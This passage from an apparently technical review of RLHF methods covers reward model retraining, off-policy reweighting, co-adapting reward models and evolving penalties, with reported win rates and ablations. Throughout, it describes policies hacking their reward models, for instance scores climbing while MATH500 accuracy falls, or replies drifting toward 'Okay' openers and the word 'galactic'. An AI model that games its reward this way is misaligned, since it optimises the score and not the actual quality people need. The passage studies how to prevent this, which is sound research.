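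The two choices that mattered most were the reward model's training data and the policy's starting point in each round. Training the reward model on the pooled labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, and restarting the policy from the SFT model each time was the most robust. A policy that continued from the previous round could not recover once it had overoptimized again in round 2. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting from a point partway between the previous round's initial and final policies. Results improved steadily on average, but the runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover.

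### Getting more from the old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, share MetaRM's aim of using only existing labels, and they don't sample new responses for the reward model either. Their reasoning is that a reward model too simple to match human judgment everywhere has to be accurate somewhere, and ordinary training makes it accurate on the SFT model's responses. They retrain it with a weight on each old pair:

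$$w = \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})\,\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{chosen}})\,\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}$$

If the current policy is twice as likely as the SFT model to write each of the two responses, the pair counts four times as much. Unlike MetaRM's trial step, this weighting has a clear justification, because with enough data it yields the reward model that best fits human preferences on the current policy's text.

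On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the references 73.6% of the time after three stages, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. Both figures are averaged over three seeds, with a larger reward model as the judge. On short chatbot tasks, the gain over PPO was only about three points. Retraining the reward model on the policy's own samples with synthetic labels did no better than PPO on the summaries, at 57.1%.

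A single-seed experiment separates the ingredients:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| Reset the critic and optimizer partway through | 60.0% |
| Measure the KL penalty from the previous stage's policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Most of the gain came from moving the reference model, and the reweighting was very weak. Raw weights vary widely, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001. A pair with a raw weight of 22,000 then counts only about 1% more than a pair with a weight of 1. The retrained reward model may help partly because it is a different model, with different mistakes for the policy to exploit. MetaRM also uses a newly trained reward model in each round, and if its rounds also move the KL reference, both effects could contribute to the Fudan results.

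### Updating the reward during training

Other methods update the reward model while the policy is still learning. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) starts from old labeled pairs and keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO. This sped up training and improved results on a separate evaluation set. *CoRe* (2026) continually refits a reward model on a video generator's latest samples.

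*Cooper* (2025) reports that when a policy was trained on mathematics with a frozen reward model, its accuracy on the MATH500 test fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With a reward model that changed alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%. However, mathematics problems have known answers, so a trainer can check new responses without asking people.

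The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes that human preference data is still necessary where no such check exists. It also warns that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other can settle on a new, less visible form of reward hacking.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, take outside judgment from a language model instead. They trained a version of Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters on clinical counseling and on creative writing, each with a fixed reward model built from human preferences. Every five steps, another language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a judge checks every response against that list:

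$$r = r_{\text{RM}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

Without penalties, the reward kept rising while quality on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the final counseling score was 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the final writing score was 60.5 instead of 54.8. Both scores also peaked higher.

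Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found. The policy still hacked the retrained model, and adding the changing penalties to that model still improved the results.
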